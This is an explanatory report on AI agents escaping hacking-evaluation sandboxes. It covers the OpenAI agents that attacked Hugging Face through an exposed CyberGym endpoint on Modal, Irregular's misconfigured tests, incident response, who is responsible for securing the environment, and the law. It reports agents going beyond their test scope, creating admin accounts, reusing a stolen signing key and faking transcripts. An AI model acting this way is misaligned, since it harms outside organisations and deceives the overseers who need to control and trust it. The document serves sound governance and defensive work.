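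The rule depends on what counts as a false alarm. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders correctly traced the suspicious activity to an approved evaluation. Someone could call that a false alarm, even though the activity went far beyond what the evaluation allowed. A clearer rule would be to stop any run that goes out of scope, whoever started it.

Whoever is on duty should be able to stop a run without asking permission, but restarting it should require approval. The person who approves the restart needs to know what caused the problem and see the pre-run checks pass again. In a small group, it can be enough to give two people the command that disconnects the server, with instructions short enough to follow at night.

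A large organisation also has to know where a model is running. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and had reported all workloads using the research model's family shut down by 23 July, but it found and stopped another version on 29 July. It is developing tools that can halt every run of a given task or type of agent at once. An automatic time limit on each run provides some protection against forgotten runs.

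### Keeping the evidence and deleting the instance

Deleting a compromised machine immediately can destroy the only record of whom its agents harmed. The operator should first cut its network connections, then copy its disks and logs to storage that the agents can't reach. For example, the files that OpenAI preserved from an outside service helped connect its investigation with Hugging Face's.

The operator should revoke credentials next, without waiting for the copying to finish, including any that the agents created or could have read. During the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had made. The day before, agents in one run had used a signing key that agents in an earlier run had stolen and left in the mirror's cache. Ozer and colleagues recommend fresh infrastructure for every run, which prevents agents from inheriting credentials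 this way as long as the runs don't share a cache.

How long to keep the logs depends on how late a problem might be discovered. Anthropic could find its January incident in August because it still had the transcripts, which a 90-day limit would have deleted. A year is a sensible minimum for tests of hacking ability. The logs may contain working attacks and stolen passwords, so they need restricted access and their own deletion date.

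Even an instance that has had no incidents needs to be decommissioned. In the university contest, the machine shuts down automatically a week after the final submissions, but a stopped machine keeps its disks and old software, and anyone with the right permissions can restart it. Once the administrators have saved the results and logs, they should delete the machine, its disks and backups, its firewall exceptions and its DNS record. A DNS record that still points to a released IP address may later lead visitors to a stranger's server. Finally, someone should repeat the external scan to confirm that nothing responds.

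### Telling the people affected

The people an agent has harmed may not know it. Anthropic tried to notify the three organisations affected by the incidents it disclosed in July, but it could reach only two, and neither had noticed the intrusion. It identified the incidents on Friday 24 July and sent the notices on Monday 27 July, a delay that would be too long if an attack were still under way.

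Whatever the law requires, the operator should send the first notice as soon as it knows whom to contact. The notice can be short, but the recipient needs the times of the activity, the addresses it came from, the accounts and credentials involved, and the name of someone who can answer questions. Details about the model and its reasoning can follow. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the stolen credentials before either company had established that both were investigating the same attack.

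Model developers also need to learn of incidents quickly, because other evaluators may be testing the same model. OpenAI learned of Irregular's incident on 29 July, two days after Anthropic notified Irregular. It learned of AISI's incident on 3 August, six days after AISI detected it. OpenAI has since said it will set clearer expectations with outside testers about stop conditions, escalation and notification. Irregular wants organisations to agree in advance how they will share transcripts, which can contain confidential material from both sides.

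Agents may leave things behind on other companies' services, and the operator often can't remove them alone. Before publishing its report, AISI worked with GitHub to take down what its agents had posted and to inform the users those agents had contacted.

A public account serves a wider group, including other operators who may have made the same mistake. They need to know how many incidents occurred and when, what failed, and what has changed. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Irregular's account added nothing to earlier disclosures and didn't give the total number of incidents.

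Notices also have to reach the operator. In July, Hugging Face traced an attack to a container whose operator is still publicly unknown, and it had to go through Modal to lock the agents out. Operators can register a monitored e-mail address with the platform and display it on the instance's public pages.

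## Who is responsible for securing a hosted environment

Responsibility for the CyberGym application on Modal can mean that a party caused the failure, could have prevented it, had agreed to prevent it, or is legally liable. Each of these may be true of a different party.

Suppose a student accidentally published the university contest's shared key before the contest hardened its service, and a stranger used the key to attack a company from the contest's server. The student and the stranger both helped cause the attack, and the administrators could have prevented it by blocking outbound connections. The university's contract with the cloud company probably required the university to secure its own account, but the university had promised the victim nothing. The country's law determines whether the victim can recover its losses and from whom.

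Agreeing on who is responsible for security is most useful before a test begins, because two organisations that each expect the other to check the network may both leave it unchecked. During an attack, the most important factor is who can stop it.

### The argument that the operator is responsible

The operator is the obvious candidate, and the argument for this has three premises:

1. The operator controls the settings that determine who can use an instance and what its code can reach.
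2. Anyone who controls those settings can prevent most misuse at little cost.
3. Anyone who can cheaply prevent foreseeable harm to others should do so.

It follows that the operator should secure the instance.

Operators largely control an instance's settings, but they share that control with others. The benchmark author chooses the initial settings, and the platform decides which options exist and which is the default. An employer may also be able to forbid public endpoints, as Modal lets managers do for a workspace. Still, the operator is usually the only party that can see all of an instance's settings and knows what the instance is for.

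An operator who knows there is a problem might need only an afternoon to require a key and block outbound connections. But a doctoral student who copies a benchmark's published commands may not realise that the server will accept connections from anywhere. That makes the mistake more forgivable, although the student could have discovered it by trying to connect from a phone.

Anyone who deployed CyberGym could have predicted that someone would misuse an open server that runs code, though not that hundreds of OpenAI's agents would attack Hugging Face. Attackers had already misused some of the exposed training programs that Pentera examined.

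The argument therefore succeeds, but it doesn't show that the operator is solely responsible. Several parties may each be able to prevent the same harm, and one party's failure doesn't excuse the others. The open endpoint on Modal gave OpenAI's agents a convenient relay, but OpenAI was still responsible for containing them.

### What the parties say

Modal points to its customer's configuration, describing the environment as the customer's own application and saying it provides the controls "to keep production workloads locked down". This is a good answer to the charge that Modal's isolation failed, but it is less convincing about who could have prevented the exposure, because a platform also chooses its defaults and warnings. And a research group may not think of a benchmark as a production workload.

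CyberGym co-author Jingxuan He also blames whoever deployed the instance. In a Bloomberg interview published by The Star, he called for more secure evaluation software, safer programming languages and formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets a specification). He wants developers to be required to give "formal guarantees" that an AI can't attack or exploit the software.

Such a proof could show that a scoring server rejects every request without a valid key, but not that an operator had left that check turned on. It would cover only behaviour that someone had thought to specify. A security benchmark has to include programs that agents can exploit, so formal verification would suit the scoring server and the sandbox better than these targets. It would also take far more work than choosing safer defaults.

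Others put most of the blame on model developers. *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that some of the world's largest technology companies skipped long-established precautions and monitored their tests poorly. This criticism clearly applies to OpenAI's July tests, which ran in the company's own research environment. It applies less directly when a contractor runs the environment, although the developer still decides to give the contractor a model without its misuse filters.

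OpenAI attributed the incident at Irregular to a misconfigured testing environment. It also promised to review how it agrees on scope, isolation, credential handling and monitoring with outside testers. A client can settle all of these before a test, so by promising the review, OpenAI implicitly accepted that it could have done more to prevent the incident.

Anthropic didn't run the misconfigured environment, but it approached its fixes as if it alone were responsible. It wrote that its internal security "was not a contributing factor" in the incidents, but admitted that its hardening work had missed third-party evaluations. These statements are compatible because Anthropic could have checked its contractor's network even though its own didn't fail.

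It makes sense for a client like Anthropic to set security requirements, because it works with several outside testers and can require the same precautions from all of them, whereas a contractor can fix only its own environment. However, a contractor may check less carefully if it expects the client to catch its mistakes.

### Irregular's account and its critics

In an August post about the incidents in its test environments, Irregular blamed "human oversight" for giving a fictional company the name of a real domain. It promised to document each test's setup more clearly with its customers to prevent misunderstandings. Anthropic had also called the open connection a "misunderstanding", according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). If so, the two companies had not clearly agreed whether the test was offline or who would check.

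The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes several security experts who found Irregular's post inadequate. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, noticed that the post gives three explanations for the name clash: Irregular's staff made a mistake, the real domain was not widely known, and new domains can appear after a test is designed. These explanations call for different remedies, and none of them explains the open connection, without which the shared name would have done no harm.

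Woodward also thinks Irregular contradicts itself by describing the disclosed cases as one underlying issue and then mentioning "many different recent incidents by multiple organizations". This criticism is less convincing, because the quoted phrase may include the incidents at OpenAI and AISI. A better objection is that Irregular traced the issue to a single evaluation scenario, while the incidents Anthropic disclosed came from several.

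The post gives no total number of incidents, no dates for the fixes and no way for outsiders to check them. CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* likewise found few details of the fixes. AISI, by contrast, had published the number of unsanctioned actions in its own incident, the models involved and the times of detection. Justin Elze, of the security consultancy TrustedSec, told The Record that Irregular should have solved its monitoring problems before selling its testing services.

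Irregular had some reason for restraint, since its clients' transcripts are confidential and it wanted to let clients disclose their own incidents first. But giving the number of incidents and their dates would probably have revealed little. Irregular's post also says it waited for "public comments from all relevant customers". At the time, The Record knew of only three such customers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. By 3 November, Google had confirmed that one of its models reached systems at three companies during an Irregular test in May, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

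That day, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave a more direct explanation at a conference in London. He said the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and mentioned time pressure. Configuring them was Irregular's to control. A tight deadline helps explain the error, but the clients may have helped set it.

Outside experts disagree on how much the incidents reveal about the wider field. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describes blocking internet access as "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, whose company Gray Swan also tests models, suggests that existing best practices may no longer be enough. Mittelsteadt's view fits the Irregular cases better, since the models didn't have to break out of anything. Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards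 could prevent most such incidents.

In August, Irregular promised a white paper on running these tests safely, including when to allow internet access. It still had no publication date on 3 November, and it doesn't appear to have come out since.

### Four hard cases

A doctoral student might deploy a benchmark for a paper, then graduate and leave it running on the research group's cloud account. Although the student caused the exposure, responsibility for shutting the benchmark down passes to whoever controls the account, because nobody else except the platform can do it. The student may no longer be able to log in. The supervisor can delete the instance but may not know it exists, though its charges appear on the group's monthly bill.

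The student should still have deleted the instance or handed it over. A research group can avoid relying on students to do this by giving every instance a named owner and a shutdown date. If the instance runs on the student's personal account, it has not been handed over, and the student remains its operator even after moving to another university.

When a benchmark ships with unsafe defaults, its authors can reasonably say that they wrote the instructions for a private laboratory machine, gave the software away and have no control over other people's servers. Free software licences also usually disclaim liability for damage. These are good reasons not to make the authors pay for every misuse, but they may still have been able to prevent some of it.

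If 200 groups deploy a benchmark and 5% of them copy an unsafe command onto an unprotected cloud machine, ten instances end up exposed. The benchmark's developers could prevent nearly all of these exposures by making the server accept only local connections by default and create a random key when it first starts. Groups that need remote access would have to change a setting, which would also alert them to the risk. The developers are therefore responsible for what happens when someone follows their instructions exactly, and an operator who turns off a safe default is responsible for that choice.

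A cloud company can often tell that an endpoint accepts requests from anyone, but not whether the customer wants it to. Public websites and demonstrations need open endpoints, so blocking them all would harm many legitimate customers. Reading customers' code to find out what each endpoint does would invade their privacy.

The platform could instead send an automatic warning when an endpoint is public, passes requests to a sandbox and has unrestricted outbound access. The platform may be able to check these settings without reading any code. It has a stronger duty once someone reports an attack, because it then knows about the harm and may be the only party able to stop it. Modal was in this position when Hugging Face contacted it on 13 July.

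The contractor set up the network and sold its expertise, so it is the main cause of an open connection, even though its client never checked the network. The client supplied a model without misuse filters and had good reason to want proof of containment. It could have got this without access to the contractor's systems by asking the contractor to try loading a web page from the sandbox before each test and send the result.

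A contract can set which company pays for a mistake and which one tests the network, but both are still answerable to the people their evaluation harms, who never signed it. Both companies therefore need to know that the network has been tested, even if only one of them does the testing.

### What official and industry guidance assigns

Most of the guidance is for organisations that run tests. ASD wrote its November publication mainly for senior leaders who authorise and govern tests of hacking ability. This puts responsibility on someone with the power to delay a test rather than on the engineer who configures the sandbox.

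In the United States, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The practices include limiting network access, coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government. The agencies also recommend giving outsiders a way to report incidents, which would have helped Hugging Face if the CyberGym operator had done so.

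The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which an AI agent exceeds its operator's limits without being instructed to, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its data. In July, OpenAI had a control incident, and the operator of the CyberGym application was the target of a cybersecurity incident. That operator would therefore have to rely mainly on ordinary cybersecurity guidance.

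Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, comes close to addressing hosts. Its *OpenAI Agent Escaped Sandbox to Compromise Hugging Face AI Repository* has separate recommendations for organisations that run agents and evaluations and for those that host or use models on AI platforms. It advises evaluators to isolate agents, secure internal services such as package registries, and log every action. It also advises them to keep a model on their own premises for investigations, because commercial models refused to analyse Hugging Face's attack records.

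An organisation with a public scoring service could follow all of the advisory's recommendations and still leave its endpoint open. The recommendations for evaluators concern agents inside the environment, and none covers authenticating people who connect from outside. The other recommendations are about protecting platforms like Hugging Face. The advisory mentions the Modal customer's infrastructure in its account of the attack but has no separate recommendations for such customers.

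The main international document on evaluation, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, does not address who is responsible for securing a hosted environment. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and the European Union, published it in July 2026. It covers automatically graded tests and excludes agent evaluations, partly because they raise further questions such as how to configure a sandbox. For these, it refers readers to other works, including NIST AI 800-2.

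NIST AI 800-2 is American guidance on evaluating models. The network links to a draft and relies on it for measurement advice on choosing benchmarks, designing tests and getting the best performance from a model. Advice on configuring a sandbox can help an operator, but it doesn't determine who has to act when an instance belongs to someone unknown or has no particular owner.

The RUSI report by Hurel and colleagues goes furthest in assigning duties. It lists technical, procedural and contractual controls for each of seven kinds of risk, 21 groups in all. It makes model developers solely responsible for eight groups, including all seven technical ones, and developers and evaluators jointly responsible for the other 13.

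That division suits the report's subject, outside access to closed models, because the developer controls the model, but it would not suit a hosted environment. In Irregular's tests, the contractor controlled the network, so the developer would have been responsible for all the technical work without being able to change the settings. Some of the contractual controls would work well for hosted environments, such as a security assessment of the evaluator before it gets access and a duty to report breaches.

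Two documents that are not specifically about evaluation environments also help. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* distinguishes developers from system operators and recognises that one organisation can be both. Australia's security manual, in its chapter on *Cyber supply chain risk management*, calls for suppliers and customers to document how they divide security responsibilities. Writing this down might have exposed the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular before the tests began.

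Anthropic's partner rules are more specific than most official guidance. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to the rules, and it can refuse access to those that won't. The rules don't apply to customers who use Anthropic's ordinary models with the safeguards on, so a student who runs a public benchmark on such a model has made no promise to Anthropic about securing the server.

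No published rule appears to assign responsibility for securing a publicly hosted evaluation environment. A cloud contract or university policy can bind an operator, but the operator may have no duties specific to hosting an AI benchmark.

### What the law covers

Computer-misuse law mostly concerns people who break in. The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). According to Above the Law, the elements of the offence include accessing a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) writes that a person who knowingly exploited a previously unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would be committing a crime. The law is less clear when an AI agent does this without being told to.

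Schneier on Security asks why prosecutors aren't charging OpenAI under the act and compares the attack to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. In 1988, a student named Robert Morris released a program that spread through the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he intended to access the computers without authorisation, but not that he intended the damage.

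OpenAI can point out that it told its agents to attack a target inside a test, whereas Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers. This difference matters because a prosecutor would probably have to show that the company itself intended the unauthorised access, or persuade a court to treat the agents' intentions as the company's. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats a company's exposure under the act as an open question for both OpenAI and Anthropic.

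On 5 August, an American appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its claim that the AI company Perplexity had broken the act by sending agents into customers' accounts. The ruling is of only limited help here because, as Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* points out, Perplexity's agents were working for human users, while OpenAI's agents were acting on their own.

British law may have a similar gap. The main offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to know that the access is unauthorised. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, an analysis by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, asks whether releasing a harmful system recklessly or negligently should be an offence. Such an offence would apply more naturally to a developer that failed to contain its agents than to a host that left an endpoint open.

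An operator that merely exposes a server hasn't broken into anything, so these offences fit its conduct poorly. The CFAA's civil provision also excludes claims for negligent software design, so using it to sue a benchmark's developers over unsafe defaults is unlikely to succeed.

A victim could still bring an ordinary negligence claim. Experts interviewed for the Independent Tribune article thought the agent's creator would be the most obvious defendant, but that a victim might also sue the company that deployed the agent or one that the agent had breached. The defendants could then make claims against each other. The operator of an exposed benchmark could therefore be both a victim of the agent and a defendant in a case brought by the agent's next victim. That second victim would generally have to show that the operator owed it a duty of care and that the open endpoint contributed to its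 losses. Hugging Face might struggle to prove that the endpoint contributed, because the agents had other routes to the internet.

In August, none of the companies involved in the Irregular incidents answered Martin's questions about possible lawsuits or contact with law enforcement. The Record later reported that it was unclear whether any authority had opened an investigation.

The new American laws on reporting AI incidents apply to model developers. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to do so within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

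California's definition excludes many serious failures. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported either from the July breach. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue about whether the transcripts that OpenAI's agents faked meet these conditions. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the Hugging Face attack to argue for stronger information-sharing requirements.

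Under a broader definition of an incident, the operator of an exposed benchmark would still not have to report the exposure unless it was also a developer covered by the law. Data-protection law could require a report if the server held personal data. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, an organisation responsible for such data must secure it and normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach. A server that holds only source code and test files may fall outside these rules.

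### Duties by party

In the table, a duty is "established" if a law, a company's existing rules or advice, or official guidance already sets it out. Most of this guidance is voluntary. A duty is "proposed" if an expert has recommended it or it follows from the hard cases, but no law, rule or guidance clearly assigns it.

| Party | Duty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Require authentication and limit outbound access | Established as Modal's advice to customers |
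| Operator | Give each instance an owner, a contact address and a shutdown date | Proposed |
| Benchmark author | Ship closed defaults and warn about public deployment | Proposed |
| Benchmark author | Make evaluation software more secure, with formal proofs where possible | Proposed by Jingxuan He |
| Platform | Offer access and network controls | Established in Modal's practice |
| Platform | Warn customers about risky open endpoints and act on reports of abuse | Proposed |
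| Evaluator | Isolate agents and log their actions | Established in voluntary guidance from IMDA |
| Evaluator | Check before every test that the sandbox is sealed | Established for Anthropic's partners, proposed for others |
| Evaluator | Notify affected parties and the government of incidents | Established in voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA |
| Model developer | Assess a contractor's security before giving it access | Proposed by Hurel and colleagues as a joint duty |
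| Model developer | Get proof that the contractor's network is closed before each offline test | Proposed |
| Model developer | Report critical safety incidents to the state | Established by law in California, and in New York from January 2027 |
| Evaluator and model developer | Write down who secures what | Established for suppliers and customers in Australia's security manual |
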